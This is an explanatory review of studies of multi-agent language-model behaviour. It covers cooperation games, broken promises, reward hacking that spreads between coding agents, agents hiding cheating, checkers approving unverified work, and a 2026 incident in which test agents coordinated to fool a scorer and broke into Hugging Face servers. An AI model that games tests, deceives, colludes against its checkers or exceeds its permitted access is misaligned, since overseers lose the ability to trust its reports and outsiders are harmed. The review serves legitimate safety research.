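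Zhang's survey describes more specific kinds of gaming. When a judge scores individual messages, agents may write longer ones to collect partial credit. Researchers have observed this in systems where agents debate. If the judge and the agents come from the same family of models, they can also drift together until the scores carry little information. This is evidence that agents learn to exploit a judge, though padding a message is much simpler than passing off a teammate's work as one's own.

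## Language-model agents in competing groups

Training on a shared reward changes a model's weights, but most experiments with groups of language models keep the weights fixed and vary who plays whom, how large the groups are, and what goal each agent is given in its instructions. This takes much less compute than training, and it shows how current models respond to a given situation. It can't show whether a team-level reward would train free-riding or deceit out of a model, because the game doesn't change the model. It's also hard to tell whether an agent cooperates because cooperating benefits it, because its instructions mention the group, or because earlier training made it agreeable.

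### Rival teams

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested whether rivalry between teams makes agents cooperate more. It followed a 2024 study of people by Efferson, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, which included an experiment in Papua New Guinea. According to that study, neither repeated meetings nor competition between groups reliably sustains cooperation alone, but together they do within groups.

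Six copies of one small model formed two teams of three and played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Two agents who both cooperated earned 3 points each, and two who both defected earned 1 each. If only one defected, it earned 5 and its partner earned nothing. The instructions labelled the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the wording wouldn't favour cooperation. The table shows how often the agents cooperated across five runs of each tournament.

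| Tournament | Opponents | Goal in the instructions | Qwen3 | Phi-4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | All five others | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Group competition | The three rivals | Highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both | All five others | Highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when the tournament combined the two conditions, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. But the payoffs could explain this without any rivalry. Cooperating with a teammate earns the team 6 points instead of 5 if the teammate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the teammate defects. An agent pursuing a high group score should therefore cooperate with teammates whether or not another team exists. No tournament gave teammates a shared goal without rivals, and in the group competition no agent met a teammate, so the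 experiment can't separate the effect of competition from that of the shared goal.

The agents also cooperated more often in the first round, even though the instructions hid the opponent's identity in that round. Qwen3 opened with cooperation 39% of the time in the combined tournament, compared with 27% under repeated play alone. Two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an unknown opponent was fairly likely to be one.

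Cogito cooperated most under group competition. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, and Tonini and Galke suspect that it cooperated more out of habit than strategy.

### Small groups and large ones

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied much larger groups than teams of three, which show little about the effects of group size. They asked a model to write each strategy once, first in words and then as a program, and had the programs play. Half of the prompts asked for a "selfish" strategy or used a synonym such as "opportunistic", and the other half asked for a "collective", "altruistic" or "prosocial" one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

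The programs played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. One was a public goods game with k = 2. In the *collective risk* game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the *common pool* game, players harvest a resource that shrinks if too many take a lot. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude, selfish or collective. In every generation the assistants played in randomly formed groups, and each user compared results with one random other user. The chance of copying that user's model and attitude was

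1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus one's own, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half of the time and a peer with the largest possible lead 73% of the time. With β = 4, the second figure is 98%. Attitudes also occasionally flipped at random. The table shows the share of users with collective assistants after about 2,000 generations.

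| Game | Groups of 64, β = 1 | Groups of 4, β = 1 | Groups of 4, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 11% | 40% | 18% |
| Collective risk | 9% | 18% | 24% |
| Common pool | 19% | 56% | 12% |

With β = 1, selfish assistants took over in all three games in groups of 64, while collective ones remained common in two of the three games in groups of four. In the public goods game, groups of four reached 65% of the range from the worst possible total payoff to the best, while groups of 64 reached only 4%.

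Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the difference. If half of all users have collective assistants, one in 16 random groups of four will contain only such users, but a random group of 64 almost never will. Groups made up entirely of these users earn a lot, and other users then copy their members. This agrees with the theoretical models, in which larger groups need a higher return on cooperation.

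The paper's own check casts doubt on this explanation. If the explanation were right, playing more games per generation should have hurt the collective assistants by averaging out the luck of landing in a good group. But when each assistant played 16 games instead of four, the collective share in groups of four stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the common pool game.

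Reciprocity may matter more, because many collective strategies keep contributing only if enough others contributed in the last round, and one member of a group of four can easily change whether that condition is met. The return on contributions also fell with group size. Because the multiplier k stayed at 2, a contributed token returned 0.5 tokens to its giver in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

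The collective assistants' survival in small groups also depends on weak selection. If payoffs had no influence, random flips would keep about half of the users collective, so shares of 40% and 56% are not evidence that selection strongly favoured them. Under stronger selection (β = 4), the shares fell to 18% and 12%. Yet the common pool groups did slightly better, reaching 94% of the scale instead of 91%, because Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over and these harvest with restraint in small groups. The attitude named in a prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how the resulting strategy behaves.

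### Broken promises

Group size affected deception much less in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each of nine models was shown its own public promise and those of the other players, then chose its action in private, with instructions to maximise its own payout. Across six games, the models broke their promises 56.6% of the time.

| Game | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
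|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering, where everyone else suffers if nobody does it | 35% | 41% | 37% |
| Ordering a cheap or expensive meal on a shared bill | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| Going to a bar that is fun only if under half go | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Fishing in a lake that can collapse | 68% | 69% | not tested |
| Contributing to a public good | 56% | 54% | not tested |
| Working on a project that rewards the lowest effort | 61% | 60% | not tested |

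Some of these broken promises harmed nobody, as when an agent promised to catch one fish but took five from a lake that could sustain the larger catch. Models broke their promises 73% of the time on average when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and 38% of the time when the gain would come at the group's expense.

In the public goods game, breaking a promise for gain always harmed the group, and models differed in how often they broke promises. With five players, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B broke 83% of their promises, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 48% and the smaller Qwen3-30B broke none. One in six of the assigned promises was to contribute nothing, which no player could gain by breaking, so the 83% rate means that GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute something.

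Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same temptations. They expect that models would also break promises they chose themselves, but this is a guess, since a model might be more likely to keep a promise of its own, or might avoid making promises it would break. When models explained their choices, they often did not mention the promise. In groups of five, another model, acting as judge, found no mention of it in the explanations for 81% of GPT-5-mini's broken promises, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B.

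Size probably matters less here because each game lasts one round. An agent profits from withholding tokens from the public good whether its group has three members or five, so an agent that simply picks the most profitable action breaks the same promises in both. In Willis and colleagues' games, players could react to one another for 20 rounds and users could copy whatever worked, so cooperation could break down in more ways in a larger group. The tests also covered different ranges of group size. Groups in the promise experiment had at most ten members, and those in the public goods game had at most five.

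A full team-level reward would remove the gain from breaking a promise to contribute. Shi and colleagues did not test a shared payout, so their results describe how models behave when they have an incentive to deceive.

### One persuasive member

In the theoretical models, migrants bring defection into cooperative groups. Language-model agents can also argue for what their group should do. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team take turns recommending a move and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

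Teams of five untrained copies of Qwen3-14B voted to cooperate in 24.8% of rounds. Hsing and colleagues then replaced one member with a copy fine-tuned on cooperative arguments from a larger model, and cooperation rose to 62.2%. When the fine-tuned agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%.

Some of the rise may have come from fine-tuning in general. Adding one copy trained on ordinary reasoning problems raised cooperation to 41%, but adding more did not raise it further. With five copies trained on cooperative arguments, cooperation reached 95.6%.

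The trained agent's influence did not weaken in larger teams, because every member heard its arguments. In two test scenarios, one trained agent brought cooperation to 36% and 80% in teams of five, and to at least 98% in teams of ten and fifteen. The same exposure makes a team vulnerable to an agent trained to argue for defection. One such agent cut cooperation in a team of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

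These votes decided how a team treated its rival. Members of a team had no private payoffs, so they had nothing to gain by defecting against one another. A separate public goods game is a closer test of free-riding, and the effect there was smaller. One trained agent raised the other members' contributions by about an eighth, and four raised them by a quarter.

Hsing and colleagues had also filtered the training examples to favour cooperation whatever the opponent did. A team that follows such advice against a determined defector loses 6 points a round instead of 3.

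### Why agents favour their own group

Moving agents between groups may have different effects if they are loyal to the group they came from. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested for such loyalty in small societies, most of them with eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a groupmate and an outsider. Then, in a series of separate tests, it could also keep some or all of ten points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the groupmate minus those given to the outsider.

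A group name alone greatly increased favouritism only when agents could not keep points for themselves. Among the twelve models that responded strongly to the name, median favouritism fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. Ten rounds of shared history then added 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in eleven of fifteen OpenAI models.

To find out what effect the history had, Chen replaced it with invented records. The table shows favouritism when the group names were hidden in the test but visible in the records.

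| What the record shows | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | +6.0 | +8.2 | +0.8 |
| Everyone splits evenly | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| The agent's own group favours the other group | −5.0 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Groups favour themselves, but this groupmate was stingy and this outsider generous | +4.3 | −5.7 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when it favoured the other group. Opus 5.5 was a partial exception, because it copied generosity to outsiders but hardly any favouritism towards its own group. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, most of the stronger models relied on the individual's.

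This loyalty can change when an agent switches groups. On 14 of 15 models, agents that had switched favoured a stranger from their new group over one from their old group. Agents rarely chose to switch, however. Almost none of the agents running on several newer models joined a richer group when it invited them, although 93% of GPT-4o agents did.

After two members had repeatedly mistreated an agent, its attachment to the group recovered more if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them than if it received an apology or got its points back. GPT-5.6 Terra later favoured the group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after repayment and 2.3 if nobody did anything.

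In some of the weaker models, these effects depend on how the instructions are worded. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose eliminated the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine stronger models.

### One agent for everyone

Agents that work for different people may share a budget or a calendar without sharing a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose members could message one another. The clinic had no free appointments, so an agent had to move a routine patient to fit in an urgent one. The clinic figures show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

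| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

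In a fourth setting, where assistants placed a group order or booking, the single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often.

Agents in larger teams were often less likely to act. In four-member teams sharing a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. The idle agents don't seem to be free-riding, since an agent that never acts completes none of its own user's jobs.

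Other behaviour looks more like defection. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score can hide harm to individual members.

In the group orders and bookings, agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Claude models made these judgements, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check them against human ones. The researchers also don't show that these claims caused the failures or that the agents made them to gain anything.

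Many failures there had a simpler cause. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but the request arrived before the agent acted in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

The single agent had the advantages of seeing every request and having no particular user to favour. The software queue gives some evidence about the second advantage. When every Opus 5 agent knew which changes the release manager considered most important, the team achieved about 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent's original 92%. The agents still worked for different users, and no lead agent directed them. There were only five runs per scenario, but a shared ranking of the work seems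 to have provided most of the benefit of using a single agent.

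## Peer checks and managers in teams of language-model agents

A shared ranking of the work helps agents that are trying to do their jobs. If an agent breaks the rules instead, the outcome depends largely on whether its teammates copy it, ignore it or stop it. Honeybee workers stop one another from breeding by eating the eggs other workers lay. Language-model agents could review a teammate's work, warn the others or report the offender, but in several experiments most copied the offence or kept quiet.

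### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with tests they could run. In each problem, one test expected a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and asked them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. If a test wrongly expected 7, for example, a cheating agent might write a program that returned 7 for that input and worked correctly for all others. Software flagged suspected cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then checked the flagged cases.

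The agents' only reward was a label from a program, which marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Agents in teams could also open a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with the labels. An agent that cheated misled whoever wanted the code but took nothing from the other agents, so they had less reason to stop it than a bee has to destroy a rival's eggs.

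Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. They involved 20,111 agents, but some were counted once per round, and 80% ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated if the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it included only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

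A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to the scoring rule, a sentence that told teams their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could run. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when it was left out. The scoring rule therefore caused the first cheating, which then spread through the shared record.

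Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against further cheating. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and 34% of the agents that could see it cheated. Those agents could still learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct program failed. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

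Warnings worked better before the record called a teammate's cheat accepted. After a warning in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already called it accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted these warnings, so the results don't show how often agents would post them unprompted.

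Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. The share of cheaters on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents said nothing, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

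The habit didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It lasted longer among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

A model that resists one kind of cheat may copy another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents examples of code that interfered with the testing software. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one such trick in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%.

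### Agents that notice cheating and say nothing

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents would confront a cheater. They put three agents in a chat with a scripted fourth member and gave each a different impossible coding task. Across seven models, 63% of agents cheated when the fourth member said nothing, 66% when it admitted cheating and said everyone did it, and 56% when it said it had reported its faulty test.

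These averages combine models that behaved very differently. With a silent teammate, 78% of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated. The confession raised this to 98%, and the honest message lowered it to 45%. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message.

The confession reached 332 agents, but only two, both running on Claude Opus, answered the cheater and urged it to tell its user. The instructions told agents not to discuss their tasks, which probably explains some of the silence. Claude agents did report the cheater to the user in 87% to 97% of their final reports, compared with at most 20% for agents on the other models. Telling the agents that an auditor read the chat made no clear difference to reporting.

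In the live teams of *The Troy Moment* (2026), however, agents typically rechecked a peer's claims before acting on them.

### When nobody owns the whole result

People in a group are often slower to deal with a problem because somebody else could do it, an effect psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of Claude agents that built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

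Each team of agents had a project manager and eight coders, who each built one part of the software. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's software, by 59 percentage points. With two less capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less.

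To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another Claude model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had run the finished software on real patient data, seen it miss sick patients and tried to fix it. The model also recorded whether agents left the fix to someone else or argued that none was needed, and it had to support each finding with a quotation. Mythos Preview teams tested less, noticed less harm and were less likely to fix what they noticed.

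Across five Claude models, a single agent's software caught 24 points more than a team's. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points. This fits the explanation that these behaviours account for most of the gap but can't prove it, since the researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the same adjustment reduced a 12-point gap only to 10.

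The table shows how much each change improved the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis software | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| A named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| A written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Group chat helped Mythos Preview greatly on the sepsis task but didn't help Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews by separate reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager were all unreliable, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, perhaps because each could still leave the problem to the others. Making the project manager responsible wasn't reliable either. The manager couldn't edit the code and relied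 on coders to bring problems to it.

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the finished software and could change any file. About three quarters of the role's benefit on the sepsis task came from testing, noticing problems and fixing them. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, hardly affected those behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious about their own parts. The safety lead and the specification each helped unevenly alone, and using both was the most reliable.

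Naming a safety lead solved a problem of neglect, since none of these agents gained by overlooking a sick patient. It might work less well against agents with a reason to cheat. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of similar teams, found that well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

### Managers who can punish

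A manager can take away what an agent gains by free-riding. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returns 1.6/5 = 0.32 tokens to every member. An agent therefore gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything.

In some versions, the five agents elect one of themselves as manager every five rounds. The manager sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from an agent, and each token spent on rewards gives an agent 3. Five tokens of punishment are enough to cancel the gain of an agent that contributes nothing, so the budget covers at most two such free-riders. The manager pays for punishments and rewards out of its own income, but it also gains if they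 raise contributions. If a 5-token punishment makes an agent contribute 20 tokens in the next round, the manager receives 6.4 tokens of the proceeds.

Grok 3's agents contributed something in 16% of cases when they had no manager and couldn't talk, 95% when they could only talk, and 100% when they could talk and had a manager. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from talking. The next table separates the two effects for groups made up of a single model, showing the average contribution out of 20 tokens. The managers in the last column paid 3 tokens per round to hold the job.

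| Model | No talk, no manager | Talk, no manager | Talk and elected manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

Talking more than doubled the average contribution across these models, from 7.1 to 16.5 tokens. Adding a manager brought it only to 17.0.

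Electing a manager didn't reduce promise-breaking among Qwen Plus agents. When they could talk publicly and privately, they broke 20% of their promises without a manager and 21% with an elected manager whose punishments everyone could see. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents broke no promises under the same visible punishments, but broke between 2% and 4% when punished agents couldn't see who had punished them or why. Each condition had only a few trials, so differences this small may be due to chance.

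A manager mattered more in groups that mixed five of the six models. With a manager, agents contributed something in at least 99% of their choices. Without one, that rate fell by 9 to 19.5 points in every mix that included Qwen and barely changed in the mix that left it out. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative peers can contain one defector but not two. Four Claude agents did keep a single Qwen agent contributing. But the rate without a manager also fell to 85.5% in the mix where Qwen was the only frequent free-rider, because Grok, the other one, was absent. Which models the peers are may therefore matter as much as the number of defectors, but two trials per mix are too few to tell.

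One defector can do great damage. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents share a limited resource and made one of them follow an uncooperative plan. Groups running on GPT-4.1 mini preserved the resource for all 12 rounds without the defector, but for an average of only 5.2 rounds with it.

Letting every member punish may be worse than no punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. Final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas they rose by about 12 in a comparable human study. The agents punished the wrong targets, so punishment didn't reliably remove the gain from free-riding.

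Electing a manager also gives agents something new to compete for. When the job paid 5 tokens per round, agents on five of the six models offered private deals for votes, compared with two when it was unpaid. Voters rarely removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48.

### Rewarding the checker

A checker may have its own reasons to approve bad work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each completed a task and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the logs were too long to send, so agents that followed the rules always had to reject.

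The pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct. Since 87% of the work was correct, accepting without the log earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Agents began by following the rules, but over ten episodes both accepted in 65% of cases. The two agents shared the points, but sharing didn't cause the problem, because an agent that earned points only for its own verdicts would face the same choice.

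Penalties for approving bad work are a weak remedy when most work is good. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and accepting bad work carries an extra penalty λ. If a fraction p of the work is correct, rejecting without the log pays better only if

λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must exceed about 11 points when p is 0.87, and 36 when p is 0.95. The penalty needed to make anyone check their teammates rises as those teammates become more reliable.

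Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward based on evidence. Without the log, an agent lost a point for accepting and earned nothing for rejecting. With the log, it earned a point for a correct verdict. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks.

Once agents have stopped checking, changing the reward may not be enough. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a similar game with three models. After pairs had formed the habit of not checking, Cahyono told them that the rewards had ended, but they still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. A 10-point penalty had no reliable effect. When Cahyono planted faulty work and let agents send complete logs, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were able to check properly once they had the evidence.

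The separate verifiers that Hu and colleagues tested blocked most cheats, but most of the verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. Even those that blocked nearly every cheat rejected some genuine solutions. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes rewarding an auditor for complaints that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising false alarms. The reward must also keep the auditor checking once most cheating has stopped, because an auditor rewarded only for catching cheats would then earn almost nothing.

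It is unclear whether a checker should share in the team's reward. The managers in Seyedin and colleagues' experiments received a share of every contribution, while the reviewers and safety leads in the coding experiments had no payoff of their own. None of these experiments compared the same checker with and without a share, so they can't show whether a share would make the checker more careful or more willing to approve bad work.

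## The Hugging Face incident: agents that helped each other and harmed outsiders

Researchers chose the teams, tasks and rewards in all these experiments. In July 2026, AI agents formed a much larger group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate security tests and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

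The two main accounts of the incident are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They received more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The accounts of how those agents behaved may therefore be too favourable.

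### How the group formed

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Agents had been leaving one another notes in an internal software store since May. OpenAI wiped those notes on 6 July, when it rebuilt the store after an outage. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that many other agents were using the store and left a request for help where they could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

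Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents that had seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought their transcripts now contained proof of cheating.

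Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on joint projects to fool a check that didn't exist, and these projects led to the attack. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took over a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and used an account belonging to a customer of another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

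### How members treated one another

METR noticed no free-riding. An agent could have free-ridden by working only on its own task while urging the others to find methods that would help everyone. A few agents stuck to their own tasks, but most shared what they found and joined whichever project was under way. METR ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts, including one for agents helping their peers but none for free-riding, so the absence of free-riding is only an impression.

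Some agents risked their own scores to inform the others. The group wanted to see how the scorer worked, but each agent's run ended once it submitted an answer. Agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report on the scorer afterwards. An agent that did this would learn nothing itself, and a malfunction could make the scoring fail. Several agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets tried it anyway. Some set off their own programs by accident and apologised to the group for the false alarm.

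Agent 49903 had prepared a more ambitious version for its own answer, but it deleted the program minutes before submitting. It estimated that the program had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of making the answer fail.

Other experiments could end an agent's run. Agent 53927 agreed to try a test that might crash its own machine, announced it and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

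One agent with a large budget had become a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. To get more of these experiments done, it told some agents to look for others with little budget left and press them to take part. One of those who agreed, KAM1196A, promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, which would almost certainly have made the agent fail, and then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget but decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did.

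The argument was wrong, although the agents seem to have believed it. A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, so an agent that wrecked its run before submitting gave up a score it could have had.

The agents also quarrelled over shared resources. They developed rules to handle this, such as HOLD, to ask others to wait, and VETO, to block a proposal. In one team, a file went missing while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate with a spare copy announced a countdown before restoring it so that anyone could object, and the responsible agent thanked it on returning. Other agents followed the rules in name only. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. OpenAI reports that during the attack, one group complained that another had "ignored our pause requests" and was still flooding the Hugging Face servers they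 both used.

Anyone could post under any name, so an order to go ahead or stop might not come from the agent it named. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as someone else and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. An agent would publish a public key, which others could use to check that later messages came from whoever had published the key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and the group had exchanged 429 signed messages. A signature is much harder to copy than the scent that protects a queen bee's eggs, but it works only if readers check it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

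METR's account contains little deception between members. The impersonation was an accident. One agent considered not sharing a method until it had used it, partly because use by the others might lead someone to fix the weakness.

### Why the agents helped one another

Rao, in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, describes a dispute between people who see the incident as the start of a machine society and people who see it as an ordinary security failure. Weak security explains how the agents reached one another and the internet, but not why some of them risked their own scores.

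ExploitGym scored each agent separately and gave no team reward, so any habit of working for the group must have come from earlier training or from the messages. OpenAI has not published how it divided rewards among agents during training, and its agreement with METR excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour. The incident is therefore not evidence of what a team-level reward does, although several explanations involve such a reward.

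Agents needed no special loyalty to do much of this sharing. An agent that finds a method for fooling the scorer can give it to a thousand others and still use it in full, whereas the return on a contribution in a public goods game shrinks when more agents share it. The agents also weren't competing for a limited number of passing scores. The reasons they gave for joining the attack fit this explanation. METR had its analysis agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined within about an hour, but it did not check the labels in detail.

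| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other test runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared tools or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| Receiving an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning help | 21 |

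Most of these agents expected something that might help with their own tasks. The agents that risked their scores are harder to explain.

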